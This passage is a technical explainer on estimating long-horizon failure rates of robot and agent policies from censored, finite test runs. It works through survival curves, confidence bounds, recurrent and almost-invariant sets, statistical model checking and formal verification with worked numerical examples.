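An engineer can extend the curve only by assuming something about its shape. If the hazard is constant, a good estimate is the number of failures divided by the total number of steps observed, which is 3/6,300, or about 0.0005 per step. This gives a survival chance of 62% at step 1,000, close to the 58% in the table, and 0.9% at step 10,000. The runs support the 62% figure, but the 0.9% figure depends on the hazard staying the same for 9,000 steps that nobody observed.

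### When stopping is related to risk

The Kaplan–Meier estimate assumes that the runs an engineer stops are as likely to fail as the runs that continue. A fixed time limit meets this condition because it stops every run at the same step. The condition fails if a supervisor steps in when a robot starts to wobble, because those runs are more likely to fail. If the two runs stopped at step 300 in the table would have ended in a fall a moment later, the correct estimate at step 1,000 would be 45% instead of 58%.

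Kubota, Takahashi and Saito (2026), in *Off-Policy Evaluation and Learning for Survival Outcomes Under Censoring*, use a weaker condition that lets stopping depend on known characteristics of a case, as long as it is unrelated to the time of failure among cases with the same characteristics. Whether robot states meet this condition again depends on whether the recorded state is complete. Late states have less recording left, and they tend to be safer when the rollout began with a push. But if the recorded state is complete, the step number has no further effect on what happens next.

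Kubota and colleagues also calculate the error that results when an analyst ignores censoring and treats the end of every observation as the event itself, such as a patient's death or a customer's departure. The estimated survival at time t is then S · G, where S is the true survival at t and G is the chance that an observation would last beyond t if no event ended it first. If S is 80% and G is 50%, the analyst estimates survival at 40%. Chen and colleagues' labels have the opposite error.

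Weighting by 1/G, as in the corrected missed-failure rate, removes this error at a price. The variance from a single run becomes

S/G − S²

if G is known exactly and all runs start under the same conditions. With S = 80%, this is 0.16 without censoring, 0.96 with G = 50% and 7.36 with G = 10%. The analyst therefore needs six times as many runs for the same precision in the first censored case and 46 times as many in the second.

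Censoring also limits tests of a model that forecasts failure times. Suppose the model gave a robot a 20% chance of failing before the time limit, and the robot did not fail. *X-CAL* (Goldstein, Han and colleagues, 2021) spreads that run evenly over the remaining 80% of the forecast probability. This avoids counting the run as either a failure or a permanent success. But it relies on the model's own forecast for the time after the limit, so it cannot reveal errors in that part of the forecast.

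### Time-outs on a real robot arm

*PhAIL* (Arkhangelskiy, 2026) applied survival curves to a real robot arm that moves spoons, towels, scissors and batteries from one bin to another. Four learned policies controlled the arm, and 64% to 89% of episodes ran out of time, depending on the policy. The curves measure time to success, so they show how many items the arm has placed by each second.

Arkhangelskiy treats a time-out as a censored observation, since the policy was still working when the observation stopped. An attempt in which the item falls where the arm cannot retrieve it gets an infinite time to success. Suppose that in ten attempts, the arm drops three items out of reach after 5 seconds, places five after 10 seconds and is still working on two at the time limit. Treating the drops as censored would give an estimated success rate at 10 seconds of 5/7, or 71%, while giving them infinite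 times produces the correct rate of 5/10, or 50%.

If a robot reaches a safe terminal set that it provably never leaves, its time to failure is infinite, so its record should not be censored. Robots that are merely still walking at the time limit should remain censored.

The survival curves also changed the ranking of the policies. The policy ACT came third by average time per item, capped at 240 seconds. It took 101 seconds, compared with about 77 for each of the two leaders and 10.5 for a person controlling the same arm. But ACT was the most likely of the four policies to beat the person's time on a random item, with a chance of 13%. ACT often succeeded quickly or not at all, so its curve started above those of the two leaders and later fell below them. A single success rate at a fixed time-out cannot show this crossing. Comparing whole curves also required less data to reliably separate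 ACT from one of the leaders. It did so with 25 episodes per kind of object, while comparing success rates at 30 or 60 seconds could not with 30 episodes.

The stopping in these tests is partly related to speed. Each episode has several items and one overall time limit, so an arm that was slow with the first items has less time left for the last one. Times within an episode were strongly correlated (0.66 to 0.71), so the arm was probably slow with the last item too. This could make the policies look somewhat faster than they are. Arkhangelskiy resamples whole episodes to calculate the error bars, which accounts for the correlation but would not remove such a bias.

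### Language-model agents stopped at step 20

Bogdanov, Manakina and Lung (2026), in *Evaluation of Multi-Turn Consistency in LLM Agents*, applied the same kind of analysis to 84,540 runs of agents based on eight language models from 2024 and 2025. At each of 20 steps, the agent could take one marshmallow or keep waiting for two at the end. Taking one early counted as a failure and happened in 14,025 runs, or about one in six. The remaining runs were censored at step 20.

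The models differed in when they failed. GPT-4o-mini and Claude 3 Haiku had a low hazard throughout. Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite and DeepSeek 3.1 failed mostly early, while Llama 3.1 8B and Devstral Small had both an early and a late peak. A five-step test would have missed the late peaks and made those two models look better than they were.

These runs are censored in a weaker sense than those of a walking robot. The agents knew that the wait lasted 20 steps, and they received their reward at the end. They could not take the marshmallow early after step 20, so the task really ended there. The results do not show how the agents would behave during a wait of 1,000 steps.

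The pooled hazard was highest at the first step, where 6.2% of agents took the marshmallow, and much lower afterwards. Bogdanov and colleagues also varied the instructions, and telling a model to act as a child rather than an adult multiplied its odds of failing at each step by 8.65. Agents in risky conditions tend to fail early and leave the safer ones behind, so the pooled hazard can fall even if no individual agent becomes more reliable.

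The same thing can happen with robots. Suppose that half of all starts have a hazard of 1% per step and the other half have none. The average hazard falls from 0.5% at the first step to below 0.01% at step 500, because hardly any of the risky runs are left. A new batch of starts would again have a hazard of 0.5% at its first step.

A failure rate per run is also hard to interpret without the length of the runs. *HINTBench* (Wang, Hou et al., 2026) compares three collections of agent runs for testing safety auditors, with average lengths of 5.4, 9.0 and 24.0 steps. An agent with a constant 1% chance of failing at each step would fail in about 5%, 9% and 21% of runs of these lengths. HINTBench can't be used to estimate an agent's actual failure rate per step, because its mix of 430 risky and 166 safe runs was set by design.

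Agents can also make the decisive mistake long before the failure appears. Wang, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, had Claude read the full records of 95 failed runs and locate the earliest fault that led to each failure. The median fault came 18% of the way through the run, and the median gap between fault and failure was 67% of the run. The gap is long partly because they placed the failure at the final answer or the end of the run. Still, a record that stopped halfway would often contain the fault but not the failure, and Chen and colleagues' rule would label it safe. In 72% of the runs, the record contained evidence against the mistake before the failure, so an auditor could sometimes do better by checking the agent's beliefs than by waiting for the outcome.

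### Too few episodes or too short ones

If a test finds no failures, the estimated survival curve stays at 100% up to the time limit. This can be wrong because the test had too few episodes to catch a rare failure, or because the episodes were too short to reach a late one.

Statistics can deal with the number of episodes. If the chance of failing during an episode is q, the chance of seeing no failure in N independent episodes is (1 − q)^N. Setting this equal to 5% gives the highest failure rate that is still compatible with the result at 95% confidence:

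q = 1 − 0.05^(1/N)

For 40 episodes, q is 7.2%. For 2,048 episodes, it is 0.15%.

These bounds apply only to the length of one episode. To extend them to an hour, an engineer has to assume how the hazard changes over time. If it is constant, the bound depends only on the number of failures and the total number of observed steps. With no failures in 2,048 episodes of 1,000 steps, the upper bound on the hazard is about 1.5 in a million per step. At 50 steps a second, an hour has 180,000 steps, so this bound still allows a 23% chance of failure within an hour.

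| Test without a failure | Highest chance of failing within one episode | Highest chance of failing within an hour, if the hazard is constant |
|---|---|---|
| 40 episodes of 1,000 steps | 7.2% | almost 100% |
| 2,048 episodes of 1,000 steps | 0.15% | 23% |
| 20,480 episodes of 1,000 steps | 0.015% | 2.6% |
| 2,048 episodes of 10,000 steps | 0.15% | 2.6% |

Under this assumption, running ten times as many episodes gives the same bound for an hour as making each episode ten times as long. But the two are not equally informative if the assumption is wrong. For example, if every robot fails at step 5,000, none of the 20,480 short episodes contains a failure, while all 2,048 long ones do.

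Longer episodes need not take more simulation time. To show with 95% confidence that the chance of failing within an hour is at most 1%, an engineer needs 299 one-hour runs without a failure. Showing the same with 20-second episodes takes about 53,700 episodes without a failure, or roughly 298 hours, and requires assuming that the hazard is constant. But if each episode starts with a push, the short episodes test about 53,700 pushes instead of 299, so they are better for finding rare pushes that cause an immediate fall.

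### Certificates from 10,000 episodes

GS and colleagues' CORE-RL uses 10,000 episodes per noise setting to calculate an upper bound on a policy's failure rate, and it certifies the policy if this bound is at most 5%. The bound is the *Clopper–Pearson* limit, which is the highest failure rate at which there would still be a given small probability of seeing so few failures. At 90% confidence, 45 episodes without a failure are enough for a 5% bound. One failure raises the number of episodes needed to 77, and ten failures raise it to 306.

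With 10,000 episodes, little uncertainty remains about the failure rate. One policy for steering a simulated car failed in 4.60% of its episodes, with an upper bound of 5.10%, and GS and colleagues refused to certify it. The policy from the earlier comparison of noise settings failed in 2.87% of episodes without noise and passed with an upper bound of 3.28%. These bounds are slightly stricter than the plain 90% limits so that they hold for all nine noise settings of a policy together.

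More episodes of the same length would narrow this gap of about half a percentage point, but would not extend the certificate to longer periods. In these tests, an episode counts as safe if its total cost stays within a budget of 100. For a simulated four-legged robot under limited but deliberately harmful noise, the average bound was 3% with this budget, 38% with a budget of 50 and 80% with a budget of 25. If the cost builds up at a steady rate, halving the budget has the same effect as doubling the length of the episode. A policy with a low bound could therefore exceed the budget of 100 in more than a third of episodes twice as long.

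GS and colleagues also reset the simulator completely before each episode. This makes the episodes independent, as the Clopper–Pearson bound requires. But a robot at work does not start each task with a full battery and cool motors, so the tests leave out failures that build up from one task to the next.

### What failure-free running promises

An upper bound describes the worst hazard that a test has not ruled out. One may also want to know how long a system is likely to keep running, given that it has not failed so far. In 1993, Bev Littlewood and Lorenzo Strigini published a simple answer for safety-critical software. If the failure rate is constant but unknown, and every rate seemed equally plausible before the test, then after a time t₀ without failure, the chance of getting through a further time t is

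t₀ / (t₀ + t)

When t = t₀, this probability is one half, so a system that has run for 1,000 hours without failing has only an even chance of running for another 1,000.

The formula comes from averaging over the possible failure rates. After the test, the probability of a rate r is proportional to e^(−r·t₀), since high rates would probably have caused a failure already. The chance of surviving a further time t at rate r is e^(−r·t), and the average of these chances, weighted by the probability of each rate, is the fraction above.

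Chen and colleagues' 2,048 episodes per task add up to 11.4 hours. If none had contained a failure, the formula would give a 92% chance of no failure in the next hour and a 50% chance of none in the next 11.4 hours. The 8% chance of failure within an hour is lower than the 23% from the earlier bound because it is an average over all possible failure rates rather than a pessimistic limit. Reducing it to one in a thousand would require 999 hours of testing without a failure.

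The even chance depends on assuming at the start that every rate is equally plausible. This assumption gives zero probability to a rate of exactly zero, so the chance of running forever remains zero however long the test lasts.

The answer is different for someone with reason to think that a policy might never fail. Suppose an engineer thinks there is a 50% chance that the policy can never fail and a 50% chance that it fails once every ten hours on average. After 11.4 hours without a failure, the probability that it can never fail rises to 76%. If the alternative is instead one failure every 1,000 hours on average, the same test raises that probability only to 50.3%. In both cases, the initial 50% came from the engineer's knowledge of the system, not from the test.

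## Checks that let finite runs support a claim about all time

Finite runs can prove a claim about all time if each run ends in a state that the test also covered as a starting state, because the runs can then be joined end to end without limit. The absence of failures alone is not enough to show that a policy will never fail. Other methods estimate the probability that a run leaves a set of states, or analyze the system's equations instead of its runs.

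| Method | What it takes in | What it checks | What it proves | What it assumes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recurrent sets | Short runs from sampled states | Each run returns to the set without a failure | Every state in the set is persistently safe | No disturbances, and a known limit on how fast runs diverge |
| Almost-invariant sets | Long runs from random states | The latest step at which any run leaves | Few states leave after that step, with a stated confidence | A way to tell that a run will never leave |
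| Statistical model checking | Random runs of a system with finitely many states | Many visits to every state in a set without an exit | A failure rate, with a limited error | A known smallest transition probability |
| Formal verification | Equations for the system and the policy | A bound on the reachable states stops growing and contains no failure | Safety from every allowed start | Correct equations |

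### Recurrent sets

Runs that start in a *recurrent set* may leave it, unlike runs that start in an invariant set, but they must keep coming back. Siegelmann, Paganini and Mallada (2026), in *Stability Analysis and Data-driven Verification via Recurrent Lyapunov Functions*, call a set τ-recurrent if every run that starts in it keeps returning forever, waiting at most time τ between returns. They prove that for closed and bounded sets, it is enough to check that the run from each starting state returns once within τ, because the state it returns to is also a starting state, from which it must return again.

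Suppose that a robot rocks from side to side, and each swing is 10% smaller than the last:

x_{t+1} = −0.9 x_t

The robot falls if its lean x goes beyond 1 in either direction. Let S be the set of leans from −0.5 to 1. S is not invariant, because a robot that starts at 1 swings to −0.9, which is outside S, before returning to S at 0.81 on the next step. A robot that starts anywhere in S is in S again after two steps.

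A run that returns to S can still fail on the way. *Recurrent Control Barrier Functions* (Liu and Mallada, 2025) therefore also requires that no state in S leads to a failure within τ. Since every absence from S lasts at most τ, no failure can happen during one. The paper states this for systems with a choice of controls, where the same controls must both avoid failure and bring the system back to S. A fixed policy doesn't need this extra condition because it has only one future from each state.

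If every run from S returns to S within τ without a failure, every state in S is persistently safe, and an engineer can use S like a terminal set.

The drifting robot fails this test for any closed set S on its platform. If it starts at the state in S nearest the edge, it moves forward and never returns to S, however large τ is.

A robot that walks across a room does not return to the same place either, so S has to leave out its position. This is harmless on uniform flat ground, where position does not affect what happens next, but on ground with stairs, position is part of the state.

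Recurrence also gives engineers more freedom in choosing a set. In *Model-free Learning of Regions of Attraction via Recurrent Sets*, Shen, Bichuch and Mallada (2022) point out that even a good approximation of an invariant set need not be invariant. In the rocking example, the leans from −1 to 1 form an invariant set, but its subset S is not invariant. For a system with a stable resting point, Shen and colleagues prove that a closed and bounded set is recurrent for a large enough τ if all its states lead to that point and the point is in its interior.

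### From sampled starts to every start

S contains infinitely many states, so an engineer cannot start a run from each one. Both recurrence methods solve this with a limit L on how fast neighbouring runs can separate. If two runs start a distance r apart, they are at most

r · e^(Lt)

apart after time t. Suppose a sampled run returns to S and is further than this from the edge of S at that moment. Suppose it also stays further than this from every failure until then. All runs that start within r of it then return safely too.

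In the rocking example, the distance between two runs shrinks by 10% at every step. One run starts at 0.25 and goes to −0.225 and then 0.2025. Every state in S is within 0.75 of its start. After one step, every run from S is therefore within 0.675 of this run, between −0.9 and 0.45, where the robot has not fallen. After two steps, every run from S is within 0.6075 of it, between −0.405 and 0.81, which is inside S. This two-step rollout therefore proves that every state in S is persistently safe.

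Most systems need many more rollouts because runs that start close together can move apart. With L = 2 per second, the distance between two runs can grow by a factor of 7.4 in one second and 403 in three. A run that returns to S after three seconds would have to be 4 m inside it to cover all starts within 1 cm of its own.

For walking robots, there may be no useful value of L. If a foot lands on the edge of a stair in one run and just misses it in another, two almost identical runs separate almost immediately.

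### Recurrent barrier functions

Liu and Mallada turn the return test into a condition on a function. Let b(x) be the distance from x to the edge of S, counted as negative inside S. With the sign used here, b is a *recurrent control barrier function* if, for starts in S and in a region around it, the system can reach a state x_t at some time t up to τ with

e^(γt) · b(x_t) ≤ b(x)

Here γ is positive. If γ = 0.05 and t is one second, a start 10 cm inside S must lead to a state at least 9.5 cm inside, and a start 10 cm outside must lead to a state at most 9.5 cm outside. Under some conditions, the existence of an ordinary barrier function guarantees that this distance works for a large enough τ. The engineer then only has to find a suitable set S, not design a function.

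In Liu and Mallada's example, an aircraft tries to stay at least one unit away from another. The state consists of their relative position in two directions and their relative heading. The program divides the possible states into cells and samples 3,000 one-second control sequences for each. It discards cells that overlap the collision region, then cells from which a collision is unavoidable within a second, and finally cells from which the aircraft cannot return to the remaining set. It splits each undecided cell into 27 smaller ones and treats any still undecided at the smallest permitted size as unsafe.

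They compared this with Hamilton–Jacobi reachability, a standard method that computes a safety value on a grid:

| Smallest cell | Unsafe region found, recurrence | Unsafe region found, grid | Time, recurrence | Time, grid |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.111 | 100% | 51% | 0.13 s | 0.02 s |
| 0.370 | 100% | 90% | 0.61 s | 0.19 s |
| 0.123 | 100% | 95.3% | 3.19 s | 2.33 s |
| 0.041 | 100% | 100% | 19.75 s | 83.73 s |

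The finest grid served as the reference, so it scores 100% by definition. The comparison also does not count false alarms, which are safe states that a method rejects. In a separate test, Liu and Mallada found that the recurrence method rejected fewer safe states with a shorter τ, but computing time rose roughly exponentially as τ fell.

### Recurrent Lyapunov functions

Unlike an ordinary Lyapunov function, which never rises along a run, Siegelmann and colleagues' *recurrent Lyapunov function* may rise as long as it is back at or below its starting value within time τ. Proving that the system settles at a given rate α requires the function to have fallen by a factor of at least e^(αt) at the time t when it is checked.

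If a system settles exponentially at rate λ, its distance from the resting point meets the condition for any α below λ, provided τ is large enough. The engineer can therefore test whether sampled runs get closer to the resting point instead of searching for a function.

In practice the test leaves out a small ball of radius ε around the resting point, where the required neighbourhoods would shrink toward zero. It proves that runs settle into a slightly larger ball and stay there. A safety claim also requires that there be no failures in this ball or in the states that runs pass through on the way to it.

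Siegelmann and colleagues calculate a number of runs that is always enough:

N = ln(R/ε) · 3^(d+1) · (d·e/β) · (2 + C^((1−β)/β))^(d/β)

Here e ≈ 2.718, R is the radius of the tested region, d is the number of state variables, and C limits how far a run can swing out before it settles. The number β = (λ − α)/(λ + L) lies between 0 and 1, and is smaller when runs separate quickly or when α is close to the true rate. With R/ε = 100 and C = 1, the formula gives:

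| State variables | Runs, β close to 1 | Runs, β = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 6,100 | 110,000 |
| 3 | 82,000 | 4.4 million |
| 6 | 120 million | 170 billion |
| 123 | about 10¹²¹ | about 10¹⁸⁰ |

Halving ε adds only 15% to these numbers, because the test covers the outer region with large balls and uses small ones only near the centre. But each additional state variable multiplies the number of runs by at least nine. The formula gives an upper limit, and a particular system may need far fewer runs, but no plausible reduction would make the test feasible with 123 variables.

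They compared their program with SOSTOOLS, software that searches for ordinary Lyapunov functions, on six small systems. Their program proved a faster settling rate than SOSTOOLS did on all six. On systems with two variables, it took 8 to 103 seconds, while SOSTOOLS took about one second. On systems with three variables, it took 50 to 131 seconds, and SOSTOOLS took 55 to 633.

Siegelmann and colleagues say the method works from trajectory data alone, but it also needs a valid L, which they calculated from the systems' equations in their examples. A large L can severely limit what can be proved from each run. For three coupled oscillators, L was about 13.3 and τ was 1.25, so the distance between neighbouring runs could in principle grow by a factor of 17 million by time τ. In that case, a run can cover a useful neighbourhood only if it meets the condition much earlier than τ.

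### Almost-invariant sets

*Data-driven computation of invariant sets of discrete time-invariant black-box systems* (Wang and Jungers, 2019) studies sets that a small share of states may leave. A set Z within a permitted region X is *ε almost-invariant* if the states in Z that leave Z at the next step make up at most a fraction ε of X.

A small share of falls per step can add up to a large share over many steps. On the drifting robot's platform, a robot falls at the next step only if it is in the last half-millimetre. This region holds 0.05% of all positions, so the platform is almost-invariant for ε = 0.001. Yet every robot has fallen off after 2,000 steps. An engineer who tested 2,995 random positions for one step each would have a 22% chance of seeing no falls.

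How many runs leave the set over many steps depends on which states they visit. If the remaining runs spread evenly over the set after every step, and a share of 0.001 leaves each time, 37% remain after 1,000 steps. If the policy steers every run through the small part of the set that leads out, none remain. If runs that start elsewhere in the set never reach that part, nearly all runs stay forever. The one-step exit share is the same in all three cases because it weights every state equally, regardless of how often runs visit it.

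Wang and Jungers avoid this problem by using long runs. They start N runs from random states in X and record t*, the latest step at which any of them leaves X. A new state passes their test if its run stays in X for t* steps. With confidence 1 − (1 − ε)^N, less than a fraction ε of starting states pass this test but leave later. If exits after t* were more common than that, the N random runs would probably have included one.

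For ε = 0.001 and 95% confidence, N is 2,995. If leaving X counts as failure, then at that confidence, at most 0.1% of all starts are falsely labeled safe. In one of Wang and Jungers' examples, the latest exit came at step 3. In another, they repeated the procedure 1,000 times, and t* varied from 25 to 76.

The guarantee depends on knowing which of the N runs never leave, which is the original problem. Wang and Jungers's stopping rule treats the remaining runs as permanent once they have lasted a long time, no run leaves at the current step, and each new state is close to an earlier state on the same run.

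The drifting robot would wrongly pass this rule with a tolerance of 2 mm, because it is always within 1 mm of where it was two steps earlier. If the minimum length were 1,000 steps, the program would probably stop a few steps after that and treat nearly half of the runs as permanent. Comparing each state only with states from at least ten seconds earlier would detect this drift, but not a drift a thousand times slower.

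### Statistical model checking of unbounded properties

When a system moves at random between finitely many states, a run can enter an invariant set free of failures. Daca, Henzinger and colleagues (2015), in *Faster Statistical Model Checking for Unbounded Temporal Properties*, stop each run once it has probably entered such a set. They need to know only p, a lower bound on the system's nonzero transition probabilities.

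Suppose that a run has been moving between the same few states for a while, but one of those states has an exit. On each visit to that state, the run leaves with probability at least p. The chance that it visits the state k times without leaving is therefore at most

(1 − p)^k

Nobody knows which state might have the exit, so the run has to visit every state in the set k times. With p = 0.01, 459 visits to each state reduce the bound to 1%, because 0.99⁴⁵⁹ ≈ 0.0099. This bounds the chance that a set with an exit would still look closed after that many visits. The chance that this particular set has an exit also depends on how common sets with exits are.

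If a robot's gait repeated every second and consisted of 50 distinct states, visiting each state 459 times would take 22,950 steps, or nearly eight minutes. It would take longer if the run visited some states only rarely.

A run can also pass through several sets that look closed before it reaches one that is, and each is another chance for an error. Daca and colleagues therefore require more visits for each new candidate. For a total error of at most δ, the i-th candidate needs

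k_i = (i − log₂ δ) / (−log₂(1 − p))

visits to each state, counted from when the set first becomes a candidate. The error for that candidate is then at most δ/2^i, and these errors add up to at most δ. With p = δ = 0.01, the first candidate needs 528 visits to each state, and every later one needs about 69 more than the one before.

The method never counts a failure that did not occur, but it may stop a run that would have failed later, so on average it underestimates the failure rate by at most δ. If the true rate is 5% and δ is 1%, the average estimate lies between 4% and 5%. Chen and colleagues' labels are biased in the same direction, but here the engineer chooses the maximum bias in advance.

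The time required depends more on how runs move through the states than on the number of states. Daca and colleagues' program took 28.8 seconds on a model with more than 10¹⁵ states, where every run ends in a single state that it cannot leave. But the program ran out of time on a chain of 39 states, where a run can pass through many sets of states that look closed but aren't.

The method is difficult to apply to a walking robot. When the robot is pushed at random, its exact state almost never recurs, so there are no repeat visits to count. There may also be no smallest transition probability, because the chance that a push's strength falls within a given range can shrink toward zero as the range narrows.

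Grouping similar states into cells creates repeat visits, but it can invalidate the bound. If an engineer divides the drifting robot's platform into 25 cm cells, the robot spends 500 steps in each. After 459 steps in a cell, the engineer would conclude from the calculation with p = 0.01 that the cell is closed, but the robot would leave 41 steps later. The bound holds only if every visit gives the robot a new chance of at least p to leave, and here that chance is zero until the robot reaches the end of the cell, where it becomes one.

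### Formal verification of the model

Bacci and colleagues use the system's equations and the weights of the policy's neural network instead of recorded runs. Starting from the set of all allowed initial states, they calculate a region that contains every state reachable in one step under any permitted disturbance. They repeat this for each later step. The proof is complete when a new region lies entirely within the earlier ones and none of them contains a failure, because all later states must then also lie within those regions.

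The regions are larger than the sets they enclose, so the method can fail to prove that a safe policy is safe, and it may never finish. If the equations are correct, it cannot make an unsafe policy look safe, as a truncated rollout can.

Whether the proof succeeds can depend on the shape of the regions. For the car under cruise control, rectangles were so imprecise that they included a collision. Octagons represented the distance between the cars precisely enough to exclude one, but the regions never stopped changing because both cars kept moving down the road. Bacci and colleagues then used a shape that described only the distance between the cars, not their absolute position. These regions excluded collisions and eventually stopped growing, which completed the proof.

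They also trained 11 policies to keep a ball bouncing by hitting it downwards, in episodes of at most 1,000 steps. They verified that all 11 remain safe for unlimited time, from every starting height between 7 and 10 m and every starting speed between 0 and 0.1 m/s. This result applies to the modelled ball and does not cover a real ball that loses more energy at each bounce than the model assumes.

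The ball's state has two variables, and each policy network had two hidden layers of 32 neurons. Bacci and colleagues also report success with cruise control and with balancing a pole on a cart. The newer recurrence methods work at a similar scale. Liu and Mallada's 2025 example has three state variables, and the largest example in Siegelmann and colleagues' 2026 paper has six.

When disturbances are random, the claim about all time may be a probability. Wu, Yu and colleagues (2024) calculate lower and upper bounds on the chance that a system stays safe forever in *A Framework for Safe Probabilistic Invariance Verification of Stochastic Dynamical Systems*. One way to obtain a lower bound is to find a function B that is never negative, is at least 1 at every failure, and does not rise on average from one step to the next. The chance of staying safe forever from a state x is then at least 1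 − B(x).

For example, a robot on an endless plain starts 10 m from a cliff. At each step it moves 1 m away from the edge with probability 60% and 1 m towards it with probability 40%. Let B(d) = (2/3)^d, where d is its distance from the edge in metres. At the edge, B is 1. The average of B after one step is

0.6 · (2/3)^(d+1) + 0.4 · (2/3)^(d−1) = (2/3)^d

so B stays level on average. The chance that the robot ever reaches the edge is therefore at most (2/3)¹⁰, or 1.7%. Checking a single step at every distance gives a bound for all time.

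The result changes if a wall 20 m from the edge stops the robot from moving further away. The robot will then eventually take enough steps in a row towards the edge to fall, so its chance of staying safe forever is zero. In a 20-step test starting 10 m from the edge, the robot would usually survive with or without the wall.
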